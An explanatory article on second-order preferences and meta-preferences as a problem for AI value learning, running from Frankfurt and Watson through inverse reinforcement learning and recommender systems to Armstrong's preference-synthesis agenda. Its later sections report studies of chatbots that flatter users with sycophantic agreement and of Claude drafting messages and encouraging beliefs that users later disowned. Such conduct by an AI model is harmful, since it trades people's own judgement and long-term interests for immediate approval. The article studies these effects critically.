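# Second-order preferences and meta-preferences as a problem for AI value learning

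## What people want to want, and why behaviour does not show it

A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone who wishes she did not crave a cigarette has one, as does someone who wishes he cared more about his work. Philosophers usually call these second-order desires, while artificial intelligence (AI) researchers more often call them meta-preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines meta-preferences as people's preferences over what their preferences are or will be. They matter for value learning, the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from data instead of having programmers write it in. Most of that data records what people do, choose or approve, so if people often act on desires they would rather not have, the system may end up serving those desires.

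### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) gave the distinction between first-order and second-order desires its standard form. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. Most people who wish their desires were different also want a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

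Frankfurt held that second-order volitions make a creature a person. He called a creature without them a wanton, and put animals, very young children and perhaps some adults in that class. A wanton can be clever about getting what he wants, but he has no view about which of his desires should move him to act.

Frankfurt illustrated this with three addicts who have the same physiological addiction and give in to it every time. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. He tries everything he can think of to resist, but fails. In Frankfurt's view, he can fairly complain when he takes the drug that a force other than his own is moving him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling one, but he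 has no preference about which one wins.

In his work on free will and moral responsibility, Frankfurt used the willing addict mainly to argue that a man can take a drug freely even though he could not have stopped himself. The example also illustrates a problem with inferring preferences from behaviour. An observer who logs only when each man takes the drug could record identical logs for the willing and unwilling addicts, although supplying the drug gives the first what he wants to want and the second what he is fighting. An observer who recorded more would also see the unwilling addict's struggles and the willing addict's efforts to keep his habit going. But narrow logs are common in practice. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommender systems, which choose what a platform's users see next, frustrate second-order desires because they rely on "uninformative behavioral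 signals".

### Whether the higher desire has more authority

Watson's "Free Agency" (1975) gives a reason to hesitate before concluding that a system should serve the unwilling addict's wish to abstain and disregard his craving. Watson argued that a second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. A person could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them won, and third-order desires would raise the same difficulty.

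Frankfurt anticipated the regress of ever-higher-order desires. He wrote in 1971 that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Watson thought this was either an arbitrary refusal to consider higher orders or an admission that something other than a desire's order makes it the person's own.

Watson's own answer was the difference between desiring a thing and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. On Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would set out, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as making for a good and defensible life. He thought people mostly ask first what is worth doing, and as a result want the matching desire to move them. Watson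 also noticed that people can disapprove of their own desires for reasons other than judgement. Someone brought up to think divorce always wicked may still recoil from it after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. In his introduction to the anthology, he asked whether the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have perfectly effective second-order volitions.

Frankfurt answered in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988). According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016), he conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" and replaced it with an analogy. A person who adds up a column of figures can always check the sum again, but if the results agree and he has no reason to expect a different one, his decision to stop is not arbitrary. Similarly, a person who finds no remaining conflict about a desire can decide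 that it is his, and deciding makes it so. In 1992 Frankfurt revised his account again, basing identification on satisfaction, a state of the whole mind in which nothing tends towards changing how things stand.

These replies stop the regress, but authority now comes from identification, with the ranking of orders in a supporting role, which is close to Watson's view. Peeters adds an objection from the philosopher David Velleman that disowning a desire can be a form of self-deception. Velleman compared Frankfurt's remedy to the case of Freud's "Rat Man", a patient who made himself ill by acknowledging only his love for his father and disowning his hatred. Identifying with a desire also differs from approving of it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), the later Frankfurt held that a person can identify with a desire that he does not endorse or that he thinks trivial.

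How much an unendorsed desire should count is also disputed. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) imagines having a sudden impulse to kill his beloved son. He argues that the impulse gives him no reason to act, not even a weak one, because he has excluded it from the order of his preferences. If he is right, a system that gives rejected desires less weight is making a mistake, because it should give them none. His view seems obvious for the murderous impulse but less so for the desire to smoke, since a person may enjoy, regret and half defend smoking in the same evening.

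Watson also remarked that the distinction between valuing something and desiring it "will not be easy" to draw in behavioural terms, because both involve a disposition to pursue it.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The most direct attempt to learn values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and the machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes an agent's behaviour and infers which reward function the agent seems to be pursuing. The advantage over plain imitation is that a machine that has learned the goal can pursue it in new surroundings, and perhaps do better than the person it learned from.

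To infer reward from behaviour, the machine needs an assumption about how well the person pursues her goals. Early methods assumed the behaviour was optimal or close to it. The standard assumption since then has been noisy rationality, under which people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Better options are more likely to be chosen, and mistakes are random and mostly small.

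Suppose a woman smokes on 360 evenings out of 365. Under noisy rationality, the best estimate is that she values smoking more than abstaining by ln(360/5), or about 4.3 times the noise level. If she spent the year trying to quit, this interpretation is backwards, because it treats her relapses as evidence that she likes to smoke and the five evenings she abstained as mistakes. Human error is often systematic like this. People discount the future inconsistently, plan badly and misjudge their own resolve, so a method that assumes random errors will mistake a repeated failure for a preference.

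*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why an AI cannot learn both a person's goals and her failings by observing her behaviour alone.

### Every reward fits every behaviour

A person can be modelled as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour, including every bias and blind spot. The behaviour is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and reward function together explain the policy when p(R) = π.

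The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Observing behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann then identify three "degenerate" pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but which nobody would accept as explanations. The table applies these pairs to someone who smokes every evening and adds a fourth explanation of the kind people ordinarily give. The figures in the last row are illustrative.

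| Explanation | Reward | Planner | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of smoking | 1 for smoking, 0 for abstaining | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Cigarettes |
| Perfectly anti-rational hater of smoking | −1 for smoking, 0 for abstaining | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | No cigarettes |
| Someone with no preferences, acting by rote | 0 for everything | Smokes in the evening whatever the reward | Nothing makes a difference |
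| Short-sighted person who wants to stop | 0.3 for tonight's pleasure, −0.9 for later harm | Counts later harm at a quarter of its size | Help with stopping |

The short-sighted smoker counts only a quarter of the 0.9 of future harm, so she weighs 0.225 of harm against 0.3 of pleasure and smokes. Every row of the table predicts that she will smoke the same cigarette, but the advice in the last column ranges from buying her a carton to hiding her cigarettes.

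Watching her for longer would not settle the question. Suppose she also buys nicotine patches and tells her sister that she wants to quit. These actions are behaviour too, and the degenerate pairs fit them as well. The rational lover's reward function gives a 1 to buying patches in the chemist's and a 1 to saying those words to her sister. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows her entire policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add no information. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward is harmless because it changes no choice, and watching a fully rational agent in enough different environments resolves most of the others. But varying the environments does not solve the problem when the agent's rationality is itself unknown.

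A machine also cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function remains under which it falls far short of the best possible outcome. This shortfall is at least half the largest that any behaviour could produce under any reward function.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

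When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One might expect this rule, called Occam's razor, to eliminate the anti-rational smoker. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and argue as follows.

Running the planner from the simplest pair that fits the policy on its reward yields the policy, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with one short added instruction. Each degenerate pair needs only a little more code than the policy itself. One has a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward, and another has a reward of 1 for following the policy and a planner that maximises it. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. Any explanation can also be turned into its opposite by reversing the sign of every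 reward and having the planner reverse the signs back before it acts. This leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's true reward function from its exact negative.

Two steps here fall short of proof, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann call their central propositions semi-formal. One concerns the programming language. The length of the shortest program depends on the language, and although switching between two given languages changes all lengths by no more than a fixed amount, that amount can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of human psychology has the one-character code "0" and everything else takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which a few basic operations, such as flipping signs or applying a planner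 to a reward, are short to write, but there is no settled definition of "reasonable". Even so, the loophole is of little use, because a person who picks a language to get the right answer must already have a view about what the right answer is.

The other gap is that the claim that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, supported only by qualitative arguments. A believable account of a human being has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, for example why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to say which acts count as errors, and people disagree about that between and within cultures, and from one day to the next. The policy does not contain this information. The argument is persuasive, but it relies on nobody having found a short way to specify these things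 so far. The sign-flipping argument is damaging enough without the conjecture.

### What would fill the gap

The theorem applies to all reward functions, so it would hold even for Frankfurt's wanton, who has no second-order volitions. It does not imply that people's preferences are unknowable. People judge each other's wants and lapses all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which observation cannot supply. Researchers can make progress by building such assumptions into their programs. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, told their program in advance to look for specific failings, such as short-sighted planning, and it inferred the failings and the preferences together.

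Another possible assumption concerns a person's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in that hand the two aims are exact opposites. If she considers the odds on the cards and calls when she expects to win, she wants the money. If she considers Bob's confident manner and calls when she expects to lose, she wants to flatter him. An observer who can see her reasoning can distinguish these aims even though the call is the same, provided the observer knows which parts of the reasoning represent the cards and which represent Bob. Brains lack the labels that might provide this information in a computer program.

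Meta-preferences are another candidate. In the planner model, they would have to settle whether the smoker's craving belongs in the reward, as something she wants, or in the planner, as something that gets in her way. Her wish to be rid of the craving suggests a rule that when a person rejects one of her own desires, the acts it causes count as failures of planning. That rule favours the explanation that she is short-sighted over the explanation that she rationally loves smoking. But the designer has to supply this rule, because the machine observes the wish only as more behaviour, in what she says and buys, and someone must first decide to treat that behaviour as better evidence than her smoking. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values change even with the order of the questions. Watson's objection also applies, since the rule assumes that the wish outranks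 the craving. Armstrong's later proposal for combining the two kinds of preference has to specify when the wish outranks the craving, and by how much.

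## When systems trained on choices and ratings serve desires people reject

A system that learns only from choices or ratings has no rule for deciding when a wish should take priority over a craving. It records a signal, trains a model to predict it, and then supplies more of whatever the model predicts will produce it. On a social media platform, the signal is a click, a comment or time spent looking at a post. For a chatbot, it is often a judgement about an answer, such as a thumbs-up.

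Brown describes how this works in a social media feed. The platform removes posts that break its rules, then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that could plausibly interest a particular user. It scores each one by how engaging that user is likely to find it. In a simplified formula that Brown takes from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), a like is worth 1 point, a comment 3 and a share 10, each multiplied by its predicted probability. Expected viewing time raises the score, and the probability that the post is clickbait, low-quality news or from a fake account lowers it.

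Suppose a post insulting a politician has a 2% chance of a like, an 8% chance of a comment and a 3% chance of a share, while a careful article has chances of 10%, 1% and 1%. With equal viewing times and no penalties, the insult earns 0.56 points for these reactions and the article 0.23, although the article is five times as likely to get a like. The formula has no term for whether the user wants to be someone who stops for such posts. Its penalties reflect the platform's view of some kinds of content, so they don't help a person who wishes she spent less time on harmless cookery videos.

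Training on behaviour may also favour some desires over others. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less between users, which makes them easier to predict. A model trained for accuracy therefore relies on them heavily. The model's predictions determine what people see, what they see affects what they do, and their new behaviour becomes training data. Lerman's framework for research explains how a small bias towards reactive behaviour could grow, but does not estimate how much it has grown.

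### What twelve seconds of viewing can mean

Brown imagines a viewer scrolling past one video and then stopping on another for twelve seconds. The platform will probably recommend more videos like the second, but it records the same twelve seconds whatever his reason for stopping. He may have enjoyed the video and want more. It may only have caught his eye, and he has no preference between the two kinds. He may think the second kind a waste of time and prefer the first, or think both a waste of time and prefer something else. He may have hated the video and watched it anyway, or not watched it at all because his spouse had started talking to him.

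These ambiguities matter more when additional data doesn't resolve them. A talkative spouse interrupts every kind of video, so the interruptions should average out over months of data. But if a viewer stops every evening for a kind of video he thinks is a waste of time, the pattern is consistent, and more data of the same sort will only make the system more confident that he wants those videos.

Brown concludes that nobody can infer second-order preferences from behavioural data. He draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that learning people's preferences requires introspection and discussion as well as observing their choices.

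### How engagement can rise while satisfaction falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. To rule out advertising revenue as the cause, they assume a platform run solely for its users' welfare. Its operators can observe only how long people stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest hoped the host would take it away.

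The user in the model consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and system 2 looks ahead. Items arrive one at a time. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all, knowing that system 1 may keep the user there too long.

Each item is worth v to system 2 on average, until system 2 has had enough. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else, worth W. The probability that an item makes system 1 want to continue is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the item's "moreishness". If the user visits at all, the expected session length is 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p) items, and the expected net benefit to system 2 is (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p). In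 both expressions, the first term covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the extra items that the user consumes only because system 1 keeps going. These extra items have no value to system 2 and each uses time worth W.

The table applies these formulas to illustrative values of v = 1.6, W = 1 and q = 4/5.

| Chance that an item hooks system 1 (p) | Expected session length | Expected net benefit |
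|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 3 |
| 1/2 | 6 items | 2 |
| 2/3 | 7 items | 1 |
| 3/4 | 8 items | 0 |
| 4/5 | No visit | 0 (a visit would cost her 1) |

A platform that tracks only session length would see that metric improve steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. The first step in the table, where sessions lengthen from five items to six, could also happen because the content held system 2's interest for longer, with q rising from 4/5 to 5/6 and p staying at zero. The net benefit would then rise to 3.6 instead of falling to 2, and session length alone could not distinguish the two cases.

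In the model, content that appeals to impulse isn't always bad. If the more moreish content is also more valuable, the user's benefit can rise with engagement for a while before it falls. The model also assumes, optimistically, that people correctly estimate what a visit will do for them. Someone who overestimates it could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, which is a normative assumption.

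### What a binding limit reveals

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2022) tested whether people want less screen time than they choose in the moment. Participants in the experiment could set limits on their smartphone use that were hard to override. According to figures Brown quotes, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, though they had no incentive to do so. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

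The experiment counts against Brown's claim that behaviour cannot show second-order preferences, although he cites it in support of his argument. Setting a limit is behaviour, and it makes little sense unless the person expects to want more screen time later than she now wants herself to have. Behaviour can therefore reveal a second-order desire if the observer records the right behaviour and treats a decision made in advance as better evidence than one made while scrolling, though the second condition is again a normative assumption.

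A narrower version of Brown's claim, that clicks and viewing times are poor evidence of what people want to want, still holds. In the two-system model, too, some behaviour is more informative than the rest. System 2 controls whether people visit, while system 1 partly controls how long they stay, so a platform could learn something from whether people come back, but not much, because the user in the table keeps coming back until her benefit has fallen to zero.

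Limits on screen time also show only how long people wanted to spend on their phones, not which posts they wished would stop tempting them. A 16% cut leaves most of the screen time in place. Participants may have endorsed the remaining use, or they may have doubted that they could give it up.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts from the same categories, according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but showed no such preference in their engagement. One participant recalled liking a conspiracy-theory post once and then getting many similar posts.

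The final sample was only 20 people, and Kim and colleagues excluded anyone who showed no gap, so the study cannot show how common the gap is. The coins may also measure what people think they ought to want. To reduce this effect, the researchers then asked participants to build a feed for a fictional 21-year-old user. On average, these feeds resembled a ranking by engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. But what people choose for a fictional user is indirect evidence of what they want for themselves, and four of the 20 built feeds much like the engagement ranking, two of them on purpose.

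### What a thumbs-up records

A thumbs-up looks like better evidence than a click because the user is judging what she received, but she may give it before she has acted on the answer and seen how things turn out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found signs that this timing matters in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not authentically her own, or to actions that do not fit her values. Versions of Claude classified the conversations, and over 95% of the main classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's.

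Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a typical case involving actions, a user asked what to say to a partner or relative, and Claude wrote the whole message. Anthropic stresses that these users had asked for the scripts and verdicts they received, so they were not passive victims of manipulation.

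Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than the overall baseline to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether it concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The thumbs-up rate was substantially below the baseline when there were signs that a user had actually made an inauthentic judgement or acted against their values. Some users wrote things like "it wasn't me" after sending messages that Claude had drafted.

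The drop in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier used expressions of regret as one sign of these cases, and people who say they regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. The drop also does not show how often people who were pleased at first change their minds. Many who do may never return to the chat to say so, leaving their early thumbs-up uncorrected in the data. People who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave more favourable ratings than the baseline, perhaps because they had not noticed anything wrong.

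Developers often train a preference model on human judgements of this kind and use its scores to train the chatbot. To test whether such a model rewards disempowering answers, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit them and drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model to pick the best answer from increasingly large sets of these answers. The share of disempowering answers among those picked should have risen with the size of the set if the model favoured them, and fallen if it discouraged them. The share changed little, even though the sets often included answers that were not disempowering. The preference model therefore favoured disempowering answers less than the raw thumbs-up data might suggest, but it gave little protection against them.

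One of their examples shows how hard it is to say what such a model should prefer. A user has a report due, has not eaten by early afternoon, and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer tells her to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other also suggests eating, but adds that she knows her situation better and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. The researchers' grader classed the first as disempowering, yet she might well be grateful for it that evening and the next day.

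### Preferring the chatbot that agrees

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants each briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was sycophantic, meaning that it affirmed the user's views, one was neutral and one challenged those views. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely than those who picked another to say that their chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

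In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those assigned the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those assigned the neutral one. The difference is small, and the sycophantic chatbot's users spent no less time with other people. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that people trust sycophantic models more. Sharma and colleagues note that the same study found these models made people less willing to repair real conflicts, which is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings.

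This evidence does not show that people reject their own liking for agreement. The 500 participants did not know they were choosing sycophancy, and the experiment did not test whether they would have disowned the preference after finding out. Someone who wants sympathy after a bad day may fully endorse wanting it. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings they found could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since a person can choose to follow someone else's guidance and be content with the result, like Frankfurt's willing addict with his craving. The users who said they regretted their messages give the clearest evidence of an unendorsed desire, but they were very rare. Signs that someone had acted against her own values appeared in 0.018% of the December conversations, which is probably an undercount.

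### Asking people instead

If behaviour and ratings don't show which desires people endorse, the natural remedy is to ask them. Brown suggests that platforms survey their users and adjust feeds to the answers. He also considers "middleware" (outside services that would re-rank a person's feed by criteria she chose) and recommenders that she could instruct in conversation. Researchers are already working on such recommenders. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), for example, presents a method for controlling them in natural language.

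The first difficulty is that many people ignore the controls they already have. Brown reports this finding from Jonathan Stray and colleagues, but replies that it applies to buttons such as "See fewer posts like this" and may not hold for more ambitious tools. Interviews by Kim and colleagues partly support him, since one participant complained that platforms hide the options in their settings. But other participants doubted that users care enough or have firm preferences to express, and one pointed out that people want different things on different days.

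Surveys about regret may be useful even if few people answer them. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform can use even small amounts of extra data to work out which content is like potato chips and which is like salad. A few thousand honest answers about regret might improve the feeds of people who never fill in a survey, as long as those who answer resemble those who do not. Outside help achieves little without such data. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a well-meaning browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed using only a person's activity would also have to favour whatever she engages with most.

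The wording of a question can also produce the answer. One of Brown's sample questions asks whether the user would like to see more diverse content, and few people would probably say they want less. Brown accepts that people construct some preferences only when someone asks about them. He describes a lawyer whose frustration with her career begins when a colleague asks if she always saw herself in it. Her new wish to paint may be genuine, but a survey that prompted it would have helped to create the preference it recorded. Asking people what they want can also lock in their current tastes. Brown tells of a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music she had not asked for. If she had specified everything in advance, she might never have seen those recommendations.

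Using a chatbot to ask the questions creates another problem if it has learned to please users. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a chatbot's style is unlikely to be enough, because so many pick the sycophantic one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users periodically, and that developers train on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. Asking a user about a message a week after she sent it would catch some of the regret that an immediate rating misses. It would help less with users who have come to believe something false, because they may be just as satisfied a week later.

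Even when users give good answers about what they want, the designer has to decide how much weight those answers should get against predicted clicks. Suppose a user says that she wants fewer celebrity videos and then watches them every night. If her answer gets too little weight in the scoring formula, her feed will not change, but with too much weight, a resolution she made in a bad mood could remove something she enjoys and would, on reflection, have kept.

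## Armstrong's proposal to combine preferences and meta-preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who co-authored the theorem that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, has proposed two rules for deciding between a wish and a craving. Under the first, the higher-order preference always takes priority. Under the second, from 2019, every preference has a weight, and a meta-preference can raise or lower the weights of the preferences below it.

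### Letting the higher order win

Armstrong set out the first rule in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a blog post online by September 2016. He was responding to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine assumes that the person knows her own reward function and is trying to maximise it. When an addict says she wants to stop and then takes the drug, that assumption fails, and the machine could as easily infer her preferences from her actions as from her words.

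Armstrong proposed starting from a person's revealed preferences and correcting them with a bias term that depends entirely on that person's higher-order preferences. A habit counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. If someone puts off work and doesn't mind doing so, the machine doesn't treat the delay as a bias to correct.

Armstrong also gave a reason for going beyond second-order preferences. Many people would want their choice between two options not to depend on a third that they don't take. He illustrated this with a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. The waitress returns to say there is also cherry, and he says that in that case he'll have the blueberry.

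But a guest might always take the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium. If someone else has already taken the large slice, she takes the small one. Her choice between medium and small depends on a slice she would never take, just as Morgenbesser's choice depended on the cherry pie, yet her behaviour is reasonable. If she thought about it, she would probably keep her manners and allow an exception to the principle. Her preference for making that exception would be third-order, and it would support a first-order preference against a second-order one.

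Armstrong let higher-order preferences always override lower-order ones because he did not see how to weigh them against each other. He knew this could go wrong, since a desire to stop procrastinating is good "but not if it reduces imagination too much". Under his rule, only a preference of a still higher order could prevent that. Watson's objection that a second-order volition is just another desire also applies, since the rule would let a half-hearted resolution to give up cake override a lifelong love of it.

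### Finding preferences in mental models

In June 2019 Armstrong published *Research Agenda v0.9*, a plan for turning one person's preferences at one moment into a utility function, which assigns a score to every possible state of the world and of the person. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI does most of the inference, but its designers have to supply the definitions and assumptions.

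The basic unit of Armstrong's proposal is the partial preference, a comparison inside a person's mental model that varies one thing and holds the rest fixed. If a smoker pictures this evening with and without a cigarette and finds the evening with one more appealing, he has a partial preference for smoking. Because these comparisons take place in the brain, two people who behave identically can have different partial preferences, which is how Armstrong gets around his own theorem. He accepts that treating partial preferences as the person's preferences is a normative assumption.

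The machine then has to work out which brain activity stands for "cigarette" or "me". Armstrong would take an internal variable to represent cigarettes if it reliably predicts whether they are present. He hoped that much better brain scanning might one day show these variables directly. Until then, he would rely on psychology and on what people say about themselves when they are likely to be truthful.

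The person has never considered most of the comparisons the machine needs, and asking about them can create the preference that the question is meant to find. Armstrong had given an example in 2018, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. Someone with no opinion on liposuction might oppose it after a description that begins "lazy people can cheat by", and accept it after one that begins "efficient people can optimise by". The agenda therefore relies on "one-step hypotheticals", questions about situations close to the person's present experience, without lengthy descriptions that could sway her. Answers about extreme situations count for less, because familiar concepts may not apply clearly there. For instance, it is unclear whether conscious plants would still be plants in the ordinary sense.

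Keeping questions short does not remove the problem, since the two openings about liposuction are only five words each. Averaging the answers to many wordings would help, and Armstrong does this in a later example, but the average still depends on which wordings the designer includes.

### Weighing and adding

Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it. The machine groups similar preferences and extends them to situations she has never considered, so that a fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. It then puts the preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up.

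The agenda gives no formula, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a woman's desire to smoke has a weight of 0.6 and her desire for health a weight of 0.5. If she must choose between smoking and abstaining, smoking scores higher. But if nicotine gum would give her 70% of the pleasure and 90% of the health benefit, it scores 0.42 + 0.45 = 0.87, which is higher than either. Armstrong expects that adding preferences together will produce many compromises like this. His own example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

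Putting preferences on a common scale is harder to justify than adding them. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, a worked example from January 2019, Armstrong measures each preference by the gap between the best and worst outcomes the person could achieve for it. A commenter objected that this would assign different values to two people who differed only in ability. Armstrong admitted that his method has no especially attractive properties, but thought the same of every alternative.

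Another commenter imagined adding up 1,000 weak preferences, each meant to score between 0 and 1. If an error let one of them reach a million when the world was full of paperclips, it would outweigh all the others combined. Armstrong agreed and suggested that a "soft minimum" would be better than a sum. A soft minimum depends mostly on the lowest-scoring preference, so a huge score on one preference cannot make up for the neglect of another. The agenda suggests the same method for preferences about the kind of person one wants to be, which Armstrong considers more fragile than preferences about the world.

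### How meta-preferences change the weights

After this first calculation, the machine combines the meta-preferences in the same way and uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to. The table continues the example of the smoker, assuming she wishes she did not crave cigarettes and can only smoke or abstain.

| Effect of her wish on the craving | Weight of smoking | Weight of health | Winner under the 2019 agenda | Winner under the earlier rule |
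|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such wish | 0.6 | 0.5 | Smoking | Smoking |
| Cuts its weight by a tenth | 0.54 | 0.5 | Smoking | Health |
| Halves its weight | 0.3 | 0.5 | Health | Health |

Her wish changes the outcome only if it cuts the craving by more than a sixth. Armstrong says that a weakly held meta-preference, such as a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour, need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. This answers Watson better than the earlier rule did, because a desire's order determines its role in the calculation but doesn't guarantee that it will prevail. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the cut, which the agenda doesn't specify.

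In a 2018 post, Armstrong pointed out that someone who says "I don't want to care about my weight" is not saying that she wants to be fat. Such a meta-preference can therefore reduce the weight given to a desire to zero, but cannot make it negative and so turn the desire into its opposite. Frankfurt thought that a desire a person has truly excluded gives no reason to act, and the scheme can reach that result if the meta-preference is strong enough. But Armstrong would rather keep a rejected preference in a very weak form, because doing so makes little difference to most decisions and because he thinks most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple.

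Later in 2019, *Full toy model for preference learning* gave a numerical example of the procedure. Armstrong imagines a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. Its preference for putting cubes in the right bin has a weight of 20, and its preference for putting eggs in the right bin has a weight of 17. It also has odd preferences about where objects sit on the belt, with weights of 2 and 1. One of its meta-preferences, with a weight of 1, is that it should treat cubes and eggs alike. This lowers the 20 to 19 and raises the 17 to 18, so the robot treats them more equally but still slightly favours cubes. Another meta-preference, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences about bins should matter, and it eliminates the preferences about the belt.

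Here a meta-preference subtracts a fixed amount, whereas in the smoking table it takes away a proportion. Under subtraction, a wish strong enough to halve the smoker's craving would erase any other craving with a weight of 0.3 or less. The toy model also leaves out the hardest parts, because Armstrong made up the robot's preferences himself, assumed that it already understood the relevant concepts, and assumed that machine learning would correctly dismiss unimportant differences between its answers.

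### Preferences about the method, and a check against disaster

Some people also have preferences about how the machine should combine their preferences. A philosopher, for example, might want higher-order preferences to count for more. Under Armstrong's agenda, the machine uses the standard method to combine these preferences about procedure, then changes the method accordingly. It can give simple preferences extra weight if a person wants that, but it does not accept a demand that the final utility function be simple, because that would dictate the result rather than change the procedure.

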